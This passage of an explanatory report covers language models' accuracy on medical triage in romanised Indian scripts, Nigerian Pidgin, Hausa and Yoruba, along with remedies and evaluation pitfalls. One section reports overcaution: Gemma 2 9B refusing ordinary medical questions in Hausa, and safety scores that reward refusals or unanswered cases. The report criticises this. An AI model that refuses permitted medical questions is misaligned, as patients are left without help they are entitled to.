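In Hindi, most errors came after the model had understood the message, while in Telugu and Kannada most came from misunderstanding it. Punjabi followed the Hindi pattern only on the translated questions, although the paper groups the two languages together. In every language, misunderstanding caused a larger share of the errors on real messages than on translated ones, perhaps because real messages have less regular spelling.

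These percentages don't measure how many of the errors the Latin letters caused. Qwen would also mislabel some Hindi-script messages that it understood. If it mislabelled the same message in both scripts, the romanised version would count as "understood but mislabelled", even though the script made no difference.

To address this, Khullar and colleagues compared native and Latin script directly, using only HealthBench questions that Qwen had apparently understood in both. Weighted F1 was 74.8 in native script, 74.7 in English and 70.9 in Latin script. They report the remaining loss as 3.8 points over 1,527 pairs.

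| Language | Pairs understood in both scripts | Change in F1 with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 364 | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 324 | +0.8 |
| Telugu | 174 | −1.0 |
| Nepali | 257 | −4.7 |
| Marathi | 263 | −8.9 |
| Kannada | 145 | −11.2 |

Marathi and Kannada make up about a quarter of the pairs but roughly two-thirds of the loss. In Hindi, where most errors came after the model had understood the message, Latin letters added only 2 points. Many of those errors probably happened because the model is weak at triage in general. The number of pairs also varied by language, with Qwen apparently understanding both versions of 364 of the 397 questions in Hindi but only 145 in Kannada.

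One question came from a person who had stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. Qwen labelled it an emergency when it was written in Hindi script. In the romanised version, Qwen identified the surgery, pain and fever as "red flags" but chose the middle label, for possible emergencies, on the grounds that the message lacked detail. The label for this one message could also have changed by chance, because the team ran the model at a temperature of 0.6. Chance has much less effect on an average over 1,527 pairs.

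A bigger weakness is that GPT-5.1 judged whether another model had understood each message from that model's written reasoning. People checked 20 romanised messages in each language and agreed with GPT-5.1 about 86% of the time (kappa 0.71), though kappa was only 0.49 in Nepali. The published check doesn't cover messages in native scripts. GPT-5.1 also had instructions to accept reasoning that left out non-critical details. If Qwen missed that bleeding was heavy, GPT-5.1 might still have recorded the message as understood, and the resulting error would look like poor judgement.

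Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer either. A model can paraphrase a message accurately and then choose a label based on factors that don't appear in its written reasoning. The 3.8 points are therefore a rough estimate of the accuracy lost after a model has understood the message, and some of that loss may come from misunderstood details.

The team also listed word pairs that were unusually common in the models' explanations of wrong labels. These included "vague and" and "lacks specific" for romanised messages, and "chest indrawing" and "cough symptoms" for native script. Khullar and colleagues infer that models engage more with the medical content in native script. But the native-script lists also contain "lacks details" and "cannot determine". Explanations for the label "insufficient information" will naturally mention missing details, so the lists may show little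 more than that this label was more common for romanised messages.

### Did medical training weaken other languages?

A model can also lose ability in a language during later training. In the Hausa study by Gabriel and colleagues, the two models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the general-purpose ones. The team suggests that the medical training was in English and may have weakened their ability in other languages, but couldn't confirm this without access to the training text.

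The study was poorly suited to testing whether medical adaptation contributes to the loss of accuracy. MedGemma 4B is adapted from Gemma 3 4B, and BioMistral from Mistral 7B, but the study included neither original model for comparison. MedGemma's timeouts also left few Hausa answers to judge.

Yang and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they are based on, using average accuracy over six tests and 12 languages. MedGemma scored higher than Gemma 3 at both sizes, with 42.0% against 37.7% at 4 billion parameters and 64.8% against 58.8% at 27 billion. Three versions of another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, also beat their general counterparts, generally by less than 4 points. A fourth version did worse than its counterpart, as did Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3-8B, MedReason-8B and both sizes of OpenBioLLM, and some of these five models scored more than 20 points lower.

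MedGemma's accuracy rose in all 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. This is evidence against the hypothesis in MedGemma's case, although the comparison didn't include Hausa. Even after this improvement, the smaller version scored only 22% on the Yoruba examination questions, about what guessing would give.

The drops in accuracy could fit the hypothesis, but an average over 12 languages can't confirm it. If a model lost 20 points in every language, including English, the extra training probably damaged its general ability or its ability to follow instructions. If it lost 30 points in Yoruba and none in English, the training weakened its Yoruba. Yang and colleagues publish scores for each language, so researchers could check this without running the models again. For Hausa, they would need to give Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B the same twelve questions.

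### How to separate the causes in Pidgin

A researcher could find where a model goes wrong on a Pidgin case by asking it a few extra questions. For the mother's message about her feverish son, these could be how old the child is, how long he has been ill and whether he can drink. The model would answer them in a separate conversation from the one in which it gives its advice, because the question about drinking could otherwise point it to the danger sign and improve the advice.

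| Advice in standard English | Facts in Pidgin | Advice in Pidgin | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missing medical knowledge or poor judgement in general |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misreading the Pidgin |
| Right | Right | Wrong | A different decision despite understanding the message |

The researcher would need many cases, because one wrong answer could be an accident. A second version in standard English would show how often the advice changes after any rewording. Even if misreading were common, the test couldn't show whether scarce text or tokenisation was responsible. But a person could mark the answers right or wrong instead of having to judge the model's reasoning.

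## What reduces the loss?

Converting romanised messages to a standard form before a model labels them recovers most of the accuracy lost because of the Latin script, but it can also make the model miss more emergencies. Rewriting only the messages that the model first classed as too vague avoids this harm. Further training in African languages helps small models a lot, though they still perform much worse than the strongest general models. Where staff are available, sending unclear messages to a nurse would probably catch more emergencies than any rewriting method tested so far.

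### Converting the message first

Khullar and colleagues tried two ways of converting the real messages sent to the Indian maternal-health service. GPT-4o either translated a message into English or rewrote a romanised message in the language's own script. GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B then labelled the converted text. The table gives weighted F1 scores.

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
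| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Latin letters, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Latin letters, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Latin letters, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Qwen scored 7.7 points lower on romanised messages than on messages in native script. Translating the romanised messages into English recovered 6.6 of those points, and converting them to native script recovered 7.5. Either method eliminated GPT-4o's smaller gap.

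The second row gives an idea of how much translation can hurt performance. The models already handled native script well, so translating it into English could help them little, and Qwen lost 3.1 points. Converting text to native script probably does less damage because it changes the letters but keeps the patient's words.

Qwen's gain also depended on GPT-4o doing the conversion. A clinic running Qwen on its own server would need a connection to GPT-4o to get the same benefit, and could then use GPT-4o for the labelling too. The paper doesn't report emergency recall for these conversions, so the higher scores don't show that the models caught more emergencies.

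### What a translation can lose

A translator has to decide what a message means, and the model that labels the translation has no access to the patient's original words. Suppose a woman types *pet me bht dard h*, romanised Hindi for "I have a lot of stomach pain". If the translator doesn't recognise *bht* as short for *bahut* ("a lot"), the English will be "I have stomach pain", which leaves out the severity. Similarly, translating *e no fit drink anytin* ("he can't drink anything") as "he isn't drinking much" turns a danger sign into a mild complaint.

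A model can also misidentify the patient. Khullar and colleagues give the example of a romanised message from a woman who is seven months pregnant and can't feel her baby move. The model took it to be about a seven-month-old baby. If a translator made this mistake, the next model would receive fluent English about the wrong patient, with no odd spelling to suggest a problem.

A service that answers patients must also translate its advice back into their language. In *Beyond Generalization*, Adegbehingbe, Soronnadi and colleagues tested translation of animal-health reports from English into Yoruba on 1,468 sentence pairs. They found substantial limitations on this specialist text, and vocabulary was a common source of errors. Advice for patients may be easier to translate than veterinary reports, but mistranslating a medicine or symptom matters in both.

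The Kenyan service PROMPTS did better after it stopped translating messages into English, but it changed its classifier at the same time, so dropping translation may account for only part of the improvement.

### Rewriting only the unclear messages

Khullar and colleagues then designed a method that rewrites a message only if the model can't decide on a label. One example message is the question in romanised Hindi about the eighth month of pregnancy, *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*.

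1. **First pass:** GPT-4o reads the message as typed and labels it "insufficient information". A label of "emergency" or "non-emergency" would have been final.
2. **Second pass:** The model receives the message again, with an instruction to rewrite it in clean Hindi script. This restores the missing letters, such as those in *krna* (*karna*, "to do") and *ni* (*nahi*, "not").
3. **New label:** In the same response, the model reasons step by step about the rewritten message and chooses again. It should now recognise a request for general advice and choose "non-emergency".

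The team compared this method with using the second-pass instruction on every message. These are the results for romanised messages:

| Messages rewritten | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | GPT-4o, emergency recall | Qwen3-80B, weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| All | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Only those first labelled "insufficient information" | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

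When GPT-4o rewrote every message, its F1 rose by 1.8 points, but it missed 12 or 13 more of every 100 emergencies. A developer who looked only at F1 would have seen an improvement. Recall fell in five of the six languages, most sharply in Kannada, from 61% to 40%.

It isn't clear why the second-pass instruction lowered recall, because it combines rewriting with step-by-step reasoning. In a separate test on 500 messages, asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before answering changed emergency recall only from 61% to 60%, which suggests that rewriting caused the drop. But the instruction also lowered recall from 60.6% to 53.9% on native-script messages, which needed much less rewriting. Testing the two steps separately would settle the question.

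The selective method can't lower emergency recall, apart from random variation, because any emergency the model recognises in the first pass keeps its label. The absence of harm in any language, which the team presents as a finding, therefore follows from the design. The size of the gain, 5.0 points for GPT-4o and 7.6 for Qwen, is more informative.

Some of that gain might not come from rewriting. Only 2.4% of the messages in the dataset lacked enough information, yet GPT-4o gave 24% that label and sent them to the second pass. At least nine in ten of those labels must have been wrong, so almost any second pass that encouraged the model to decide could have helped. A fair control would ask the model to reconsider the original message without rewriting it. The team also designed the method after studying the models' errors and seems to have tested it on the same messages, so the gain on new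 messages may be smaller.

With selective rewriting, GPT-4o wrote 24% less text and Qwen 52% less than when they rewrote every message, according to the totals in the paper's appendix. The savings of 76% and 85% given in the main text appear to be the shares of messages that skipped the second pass.

### Training small models in more languages

Another approach is to change the model instead of the message. Yang and colleagues trained MedGemma 4B and three sizes of Qwen3 on medical questions in the 12 languages of their benchmark. For MedGemma and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, they added worked answers from a larger model, gpt-oss-120B. They favoured questions that the larger model answered correctly and consistently in three attempts, had GPT-5-mini check the reasoning, and translated the results.

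MedGemma's average score across all languages and tests rose from 42.0% to 57.3%. Averaging the published results for each African language shows a rise from 38.4% to 55.8% in Swahili, 27.7% to 50.5% in Zulu, 22.6% to 46.4% in Yoruba and 16.5% to 45.3% in Wolof. These averages cover four examination tests and two tests that use pairs of statements, and MedGemma improved far more on the statement pairs.

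| Language | Examination questions, before | After | Statement pairs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 57% | 54% | 86% |
| Swahili | 38% | 44% | 38% | 79% |
| Zulu | 27% | 40% | 30% | 72% |
| Yoruba | 19% | 36% | 30% | 67% |
| Wolof | 17% | 37% | 16% | 63% |

Much of the improvement on statement pairs must come from learning the task. One of those two tests, BioNLI, has only two possible labels, and the original MedGemma got 36.5% right in English, below the 50% expected from guessing. After training, it got 84%. The model could hardly have been that poor at English, so it probably learned what the labels meant and how to format its answers.

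The exam results are a better measure of the model's gains in each language. Its scores in Yoruba and Wolof roughly doubled, but it still got almost two-thirds of the questions wrong.

Training also lowered the English scores of MedGemma and the two larger Qwen3 models on the same three of the four examination tests. On MedQA, MedGemma fell from 62.9% to 54.8%. Yang and colleagues report improvements in every well-resourced language, which is true of the averages but leaves out these losses. A clinic with patients who write in both English and Yoruba would have to weigh the gains in Yoruba against the losses in English.

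The training and test questions were also closely related: excluding the worked answers, about 96% of the training items came from the same six collections as the test questions. The test questions were separate from the training items, but they had the same style, and the team translated both sets with the same machine method. The model could have learned the style of these exams, or of the machine-translated Yoruba, without improving as much at understanding what patients write. Testing it on messages written by Yoruba speakers would show how much of the gain carries over to them.

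The team can't release the trained models for now because some of the training data is based on clinical notes with restrictions on sharing. The code and most of the data are public, so other developers could repeat the work. The team used 16 high-end graphics processors, but a health ministry would need to train a model only once and could then run it on modest hardware. The ministry would also need new data for Hausa, Igbo and Pidgin, which are not among the dataset's 20 languages.

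### Letting the model look things up

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of trusted documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. The model can then answer from a current treatment guideline or medicine leaflet instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Meets Local Languages for Improved Drug Information Access and Comprehension* (Ismail, Opeyemi and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to information about medicines and argues that many medication errors happen because people can't easily find or understand it.

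Retrieval should help most when a model lacks a fact or has an outdated one. If a model answering in Hausa recommends chloroquine for malaria, retrieving the current Nigerian guideline could correct it. The models in *NaijaFacts* could answer few questions about Nigeria even in English, and looking up the answers is an obvious solution.

Retrieving documents helps less when the model misinterprets the patient's message. The search has to match a question in Yoruba to a leaflet that may be in English, and if it misinterprets a symptom or the name of a medicine, it may retrieve the wrong page. The model could then give bad advice and cite a genuine document in support, which would make the mistake harder to notice. Researchers should therefore measure how often the search finds the right passage in each language, and how often the model answers correctly once it has that passage.

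### Better instructions

Changing a model's instructions takes minutes, and the right addition can improve triage. In the test on 500 messages, GPT-4o recognised 53% of emergencies with a basic instruction. Adding triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms raised this to 61%, while weighted F1 hardly changed. Giving the model a few labelled examples instead lowered it to 48%. The sample contained a limited number of emergencies, so the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

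Xu and colleagues worked with medical experts to write a corrective instruction for a different problem, which is that models tend to leave out useful information when people ask in plain words. The instruction tells the model to keep the medical content the same however the person writes, and to adapt only the style. Where relevant, the answer should include an explanation, the limits of what is safe, signs that call for professional care, and practical next steps. The instruction also forbids stock disclaimers, empty reassurance and unexplained referrals.

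Most of the five models then left out less. The main score improved most for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 8%) and Qwen3.6-Plus (about 6%). If these are percentages of the models' average scores, the gains are about 0.19 and 0.13 points on the five-point scale, at least as large as the 0.117-point average effect of plain wording.

However, the instruction could have improved answers to both plain and technical questions, so a better average doesn't mean the gap between them closed. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the instruction covers much the same content that earns points in the scoring system. The questions were all low-risk and in English or Chinese. An instruction to state when a child needs urgent care could help the feverish boy's mother, but only if the model has understood that he can't drink.

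### A stronger model or a nurse

Switching to a stronger model can bring a larger gain than retraining a small one. On the 125 MedExpQA exam questions in Yoruba, retraining raised MedGemma 4B's score from 22% to 49%. Without retraining, gpt-oss-20B scored 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83%. The best retrained model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 66% across all tests and languages, compared with 77% for Gemini.

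Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a model's answer in the Rwandan study cost less than half a US cent. Connectivity matters more, but it affects some services much more than others. Patients using a text-message service need only a phone signal, because the service already receives their messages on a central computer, which can pass them to a model in a data centre. A tool that has to work inside a health centre without internet is limited to models that run on local hardware.

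A stronger model doesn't remove the need for people, though. Four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised only about two-thirds of the emergencies in the Indian messages. On average, they labelled them as follows:

| True emergencies | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "emergency" | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Labelled "insufficient information" | 11.9% | 19.4% |
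| Labelled "non-emergency" | 21.2% | 15.3% |

(These shares don't fit the much lower rates of missed emergencies that the paper gives elsewhere, but they account for every emergency.)

If a nurse read every message with either of the first two labels, about 85% of romanised emergencies would reach a person, compared with 79% of those in native script. The models' tendency to classify romanised messages as vague would then help patients. Selective rewriting can't exceed this 85%, because it never revisits a message labelled "non-emergency". With GPT-4o, it raised emergency recall to only 69%.

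Selective rewriting could do harm in a service that already sends unclear messages to nurses. The second pass might relabel an emergency from "insufficient information" to "non-emergency", and the nurse would no longer see it. Khullar and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A service with enough staff should send unclear messages straight to a nurse and use the second pass only to decide which ones the nurse reads first.

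Reviewing unclear messages takes staff time. GPT-4o labelled 24% of messages unclear, or 240 in every 1,000. If a nurse took two minutes to read and answer each one, that would be eight hours' work, on top of the messages labelled as emergencies. A service without enough staff for this could use the second pass to classify some of the unclear messages, as long as it checks a sample of those labelled "non-emergency".

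Neither method catches the 15% of romanised emergencies that models confidently label as routine. Several models could label each message and send it to a nurse if they disagree. The four leading models all agreed on 56.8% of romanised messages and 66.5% of those in native script, so nurses would read about 43% of romanised messages. Nobody seems to have tested how many more emergencies this would find.

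In a health centre without internet, the health worker can clarify an unclear message in person. A small local model could have the worker fill in a checklist of danger signs, as Iyawo's form does, instead of interpreting *e no fit drink* by itself.

### Which remedies have researchers tried on Pidgin?

The experiments on script conversion, selective rewriting, retraining and the corrective instruction did not include Nigerian Pidgin. Two studies described earlier did, but neither shows fewer errors in diagnosis or triage. In the WARRI translation test, worked examples helped GPT-4o much less with writing Naija than with writing the BBC's variety. The depression-screening study by Olufadewa and colleagues suggests that training on real Pidgin speech may help, but its test was very small.

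People already write Pidgin in Latin letters, so script conversion doesn't apply. A developer could instead standardise the spelling or translate the message into standard English. Translation may work fairly well with strong models, since they can read much of what Pidgin speakers write, but it could also remove the small words that describe a danger sign.

Researchers could compare these options on a set of cases with known urgency, each written in both Pidgin and standard English. A model would label the urgency of each Pidgin case as written, after translation into English, and after a second look without translation. Researchers should also run each method on the standard English versions, because a remedy that raises accuracy by five points in both languages gives patients who write in Pidgin better answers but leaves the accuracy gap between the languages unchanged.

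## Why does a good score in standard English overstate safety?

A high score on medical questions in standard English does not show that a model will be safe in a Nigerian clinic unless the clinic resembles the test. Patients' words have to reach the model in similar English, local diseases and treatments have to match those in the questions, and the clinic has to run the same model that the developer tested. The test also has to count the mistakes that hurt people. Any of these conditions can fail without changing the English score.

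### Weighting accuracy by what patients write

If patients write in several varieties, a model's accuracy in use is a weighted average:

> Expected accuracy = sum, over all varieties, of (share of patients using the variety × accuracy in that variety)

N-ATLaS, the Nigerian model in Gabriel and Yusuf's experiment, got 85% of cases right in standard English, 55% in Pidgin and 75% in Yoruba-inflected English. If 30% of a clinic's patients wrote in standard English, 50% in Pidgin and 20% in Yoruba-inflected English, the model would get 68% of cases right at those rates, 17 percentage points below its standard English score.

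| Variety | Share of patients | Accuracy | Right answers per 100 patients | Wrong answers per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 30% | 85% | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Pidgin | 50% | 55% | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Yoruba-inflected English | 20% | 75% | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| All patients | 100% | 68% | 68.0 | 32.0 |

This clinic should expect 32 wrong answers per 100 patients, compared with the 15 it would expect from the English score. Patients who write in Pidgin make up half of the total but receive 70% of the wrong answers.

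The English score can also mislead a clinic choosing between models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in standard English, lower than N-ATLaS, but with this mix of patients its expected accuracy is 68.5%, practically the same as N-ATLaS's.

These results illustrate a general method rather than forecast a clinic's accuracy, because the mix of patients is invented and each accuracy comes from only 20 cases. The Wilson interval for 11 right answers out of 20 runs from 34% to 74%, and that uncertainty alone would put the clinic's expected accuracy anywhere from 58% to 78%. The calculation also assumes that patients who write in Pidgin have illnesses no harder to diagnose than other patients' are. A developer who knows what a clinic's patients write can repeat it with better numbers.

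### African medical questions in standard English

A model can also do worse in an African clinic even when everyone writes perfect standard English, because diseases, medicines and guidelines differ between countries. The main evidence comes from *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 15,275 medical questions, all in English. It includes 3,910 multiple-choice questions from experts, 10,000 questions of the kind a member of the public might ask, and smaller sets of other types.

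Asiedu's *AfriMed-QA* (2025), an article from Google Research, lists the project's partners. They include the speech-technology company Intron Health, the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, the Federation of African Medical Students Association and the research groups SisonkeBiotik and BioRAMP. The Gates Foundation and the health organisation PATH supported the work. In all, 621 people contributed questions, and about half of the questions came from Nigeria. (The project's count of 16 countries includes the Philippines, the United States and Australia.)

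Olatunji and colleagues compared models' scores on the experts' multiple-choice questions with their scores on MedQA, which is based on American licensing exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | MedQA | African expert questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 79.3 | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 77.7 | −5.6 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9 | 75.7 | −4.2 |
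| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5 | 56.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.7 | 61.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1 | 64.5 | +2.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6 | 66.6 | +8.0 |

Of the 29 models scored on both MedQA and the African questions, 21 did worse on the African questions, but the average drop was only about 2 points. The most accurate models tended to drop further. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by 8.3 points on MedQA but by only 3.6 points on the African questions, so a hospital that judged GPT-4o by MedQA would have expected more than twice the improvement found on the African questions.

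This gap comes from the content of the questions, not from dialect. One published question describes a 29-year-old woman with muscle weakness, "elevated creatine kinase levels" and HIV, in the same textbook English as MedQA. If she described her weakness in Pidgin, any drop in score from the wording would add to the drop from the content.

Olatunji and colleagues attribute the gap between MedQA and AfriMed-QA scores partly to local differences in medicine. Rashes look different on darker skin, cancer patients often seek care later than in Western countries, and a treatment may not be available. This is plausible, but comparing the scores can't confirm it because the two sets of questions aren't matched. GPT-4o got 87% of the Kenyan questions right and 73% of the Nigerian ones, a bigger difference than the gap between the two benchmarks. The Nigerian set has many questions on pathology and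 children's medicine, which were both hard for the models. Models also did relatively well on questions that mention an African place, the opposite of what we would expect if they lacked local knowledge, although trainees wrote most of those questions and may have made them easier.

Two other differences could widen the gap. Most of the African questions have five options and MedQA's have four, so a guess is less likely to be right, but this explains less than a point of the drop in GPT-4o's score. MedQA's questions have also been public since 2020, so the strongest models may have seen some of them in training. If so, their MedQA scores are too high, which is another reason not to treat those scores as a measure of safety.

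Model size made a much larger difference than the origin of the questions. The best models scored over 75% on the African questions, while most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored between 40% and 60%. If a health ministry reads about a frontier model's results and then installs an 8-billion-parameter model in centres without internet, those results don't show how well the installed model performs. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones of every size probably do better.

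Members of the public also rated answers to the everyday health questions, and gave GPT-4o's an average of 4.3 out of 5 for relevance but only 1.9 for reflecting the local African context. A medically correct answer can be useless if it recommends a medicine the local pharmacy doesn't stock, though some answers, such as advice on resting a sprained ankle, don't need local detail.

### A perfect safety score for models that gave no answer

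*IyàwóBench* tests triage on 200 fever cases, which is closer to a health worker's job than an examination is. Gabriel and colleagues built it for Nigerian primary health centres, but a program generated the cases from summary statistics of 1,200 real visits to 19 centres during two weeks of April 2026. The cases contain none of the patients' own words, and the models received every case in English.

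The benchmark's makers also have an interest in the results, which they disclose. Gabriel's product, Iyawo, runs on Claude Sonnet, the model that came first in the test. One author assigned all the correct answers, and no panel of doctors checked them. The published labels aren't fully consistent. One table labels all 47 cases of uncomplicated malaria for treatment on the spot, but the totals show only 40 cases with that label.

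Gabriel and colleagues' experiment didn't test their conclusion that "clinically engineered systems" with built-in guidelines outperform general-purpose models by up to 28.5 points. They gave every model the same instruction, which named the guidelines but included none of their text, so they were testing Claude as a general-purpose model too.

A model can get a perfect "safety score" on the benchmark without giving any usable answers. The score is the share of the 100 most urgent cases that a model did *not* label for treatment on the spot. All six models scored 100%, but Qwen 3 32B labelled only two of 200 cases correctly and GPT-OSS 20B only one, because almost none of their replies contained a label that the scoring program could read. A missing label counted as safe because it wasn't "treat here". The team limited replies to 150 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length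 before answering.

A program that labelled every patient "refer now" would score well, although it would send every child with simple malaria to hospital. The score also treats same-day referral as safe for a patient with meningitis who needs to leave within the hour. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores unnecessary referrals and that models may have scored well by being cautious. The paper doesn't report emergency recall, the share of emergencies that a model correctly identifies, which would have been more informative.

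### Refusals and confident mistakes

Some safety tests ask a model for something harmful, such as false medical claims to spread online, and count how often it refuses. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* does this with requests for misinformation. These tests help show whether people can misuse a model, but they can't measure whether its medical advice is right.

The mother of the feverish four-year-old isn't asking for anything harmful. A model could respond to her in at least four ways:

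| Response | Result in a refusal test | Effect on the child |
|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care | Answered | Gets help |
| Advises fluids and rest, with confidence | Answered | May die at home |
| Asks whether the child can drink at all | Answered | Gets help after a short delay |
| Refuses to give medical advice | Refused | Depends on what the mother does next |

A refusal test can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, and if it counts every refusal as safe, it also scores a refusal above a correct answer. This matters more in languages that a model handles badly. In the Hausa study, Gemma 2 9B often refused to answer ordinary medical questions, while other local models gave wrong answers. A test that counted refusals would have ranked Gemma as the safest of these models because it left ordinary questions unanswered.

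Patients who are refused an answer know they still need help, but those given fluent, mistaken advice have no reason to look further. Researchers therefore need to grade the recommended action, as the Hausa study did, and report confident errors separately from refusals and requests for more detail.

### When patients speak instead of typing

Many patients would rather speak than type, and some can't read or write the language they speak. A voice service normally uses one program to turn speech into text and a language model to answer it. If researchers test the language model on clean text, they miss the mistakes the speech program makes.

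Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, measured these mistakes in Hausa. Ten speakers from six northern Nigerian states each read out 25 medical sentences, which two doctors had checked and corrected. MMS, a speech recogniser that covers many languages, transcribed the 250 recordings. The team then calculated the word error rate:

> Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

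The word error rate was 29.6%, or roughly three errors for every ten words. Adding statistics on which Hausa words tend to follow one another reduced it to 23.3%. Most of that improvement didn't depend on medical text, since statistics from general Hausa text alone reduced the rate to 24.0%.

The recogniser often missed medical words. It missed 48% of the words for medicines and treatments before the improvement and 31% after. It missed 57% of the words for parts of the body both before and after. The shortest sentences, everyday health phrases of five to eight words, had the highest error rate, at 41% before the improvement and 35% after. This is worrying because patients are more likely to use such phrases than long clinical sentences, but the result comes from only eight sentences.

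Many of the errors may be harmless. Only about 7% of characters were wrong, so a typical mistake changed a letter or two, and a good language model can often understand a misspelled word. But the recordings were easier to transcribe than real calls would be, such as one from a frightened parent outside a busy clinic. The speakers read prepared sentences in quiet rooms, and few were over 35.

The same error rate can hide very different risks. If a speech recogniser drops *no* from *e no fit drink* ("he can't drink"), the text becomes *e fit drink* ("he can drink"). The missing word reverses the danger sign, so the language model can reason correctly from the text and still conclude that the child isn't dehydrated. Suppose the recogniser preserves the danger sign in 80% of emergencies, and the language model recognises 90% of those but misses every emergency where the sign is lost. The service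 as a whole then catches 72% of emergencies, even though the model would score 90% on a text test.

The Rwandan study gave the models corrected transcripts, so it couldn't measure how much transcription errors worsen their advice. A test of the complete service would start with recordings of patients and compare the final advice with the advice the same model gives from a correct transcript.

### Can an English score still be a fair guide?

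Developers can reasonably reply to the weighted calculation that the model may never receive any Pidgin. Health workers in Oyo State fill in a form, and many probably write their notes in English. If 90% of the text a clinic sends to N-ATLaS is in standard English and 5% is in each of the other two varieties, the model's expected accuracy is 83%, only 2 points below its English score.

A good score on English notes could still overstate the safety of the patient's care. A worker who translates a complaint can leave out a symptom, just as a program can, and a test that begins with the English notes won't detect the omission. Developers could check how much this matters by recording some consultations, with consent, and comparing what patients said with what workers entered. The recordings would also show the real mix of languages for the calculation.

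Another reply is that models should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which may come from an overworked health worker with little training, or from nobody. In *AfriMed-QA*, clinicians rated answers to the multiple-choice questions without knowing who or what had written them. They saw some possibility of harm in 2.7% of their ratings of human answers, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for the small model Llama 3 8B. In the Rwandan study, the best models also scored higher than local doctors and nurses.

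Comparing a model with clinicians is fairer than expecting it never to make mistakes, but the comparison has to be made in the patient's language. Suppose a nurse who speaks English and Pidgin makes the right decision for 75% of patients in each language, while a model gets 85% right in English and 70% in Pidgin. A trial conducted only in English would support using the model for both groups, even though it does worse than the nurse for Pidgin speakers.

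A harm rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Gabriel and colleagues cite an evaluation in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, which found that 7.8% of a model's recommendations were actively harmful. To judge whether patients were worse off with the model, we would also need to know how often clinicians make harmful decisions without it.

The strongest objection is that frontier models may lose little accuracy outside standard English. The recent proprietary models tested in Swahili and Zulu came close to their English scores, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did about as well on factual questions in Nigerian languages as in English. If a model scored 88% in standard English and 4 points lower in each of the other two varieties, its expected accuracy in the invented clinic would be 85%. Errors would rise from 12 to 15 per 100 patients, a modest increase compared with the gap between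 a strong model and a weak one.

For a service that uses one of these models over the internet, the English score may therefore be a reasonable first estimate. But nobody seems to have published results for such a model on matched medical cases in Pidgin, though the experiment would cost little. A clinic that runs a small local model can't use the English score this way, since small models have shown the largest losses.

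### Fifteen thousand questions a day

A small loss in performance affects more patients when a service is large. PROMPTS, the Kenyan maternal-health service, receives about 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). It has an estimated 700,000 users a year in 24 Kenyan counties, and it reads messages in English, Swahili and the urban slang Sheng. Jacaranda Health, which runs it, has also built versions for speakers of Twi in Ghana and Hausa in Nigeria.

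Jacaranda's system flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent, or roughly 1,050 a day. These skip the automatic replies and go into a queue for nurses, who can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to answer, monitor and audit messages around the clock. If all 18 worked every day and did nothing else, each would handle about 58 flagged messages in an eight-hour shift, with around eight minutes for each. The service therefore can't simply flag far more messages to be safe.

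This design addresses many of the problems with language models well, because a nurse makes the decision when the system flags a case as dangerous, but it depends on the system flagging those cases. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher interviewed by NPR, asked what happens when a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine, and how quickly anyone would notice. NPR reports that staff audit the quality of answers, but gives no figure for missed emergencies.

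Suppose that 750 of the 15,000 messages a day (5%) are true emergencies, and that half of these are in a language or style in which emergency recall is 5 points lower than in standard English. The service would miss about 19 more emergencies a day, or nearly 7,000 a year. Overall accuracy would fall by only about an eighth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a monthly report.

Nurses could find missed emergencies by reading a random sample of the messages the system didn't flag. If one in 200 of those were an emergency, a nurse who read 200 a day would find about one a day, and after a few months the service would have a usable estimate of how many it misses. To find out whether women who write in Sheng or Swahili are at greater risk, Jacaranda would need a large enough sample in each language. It may already do this, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

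### What regulators require

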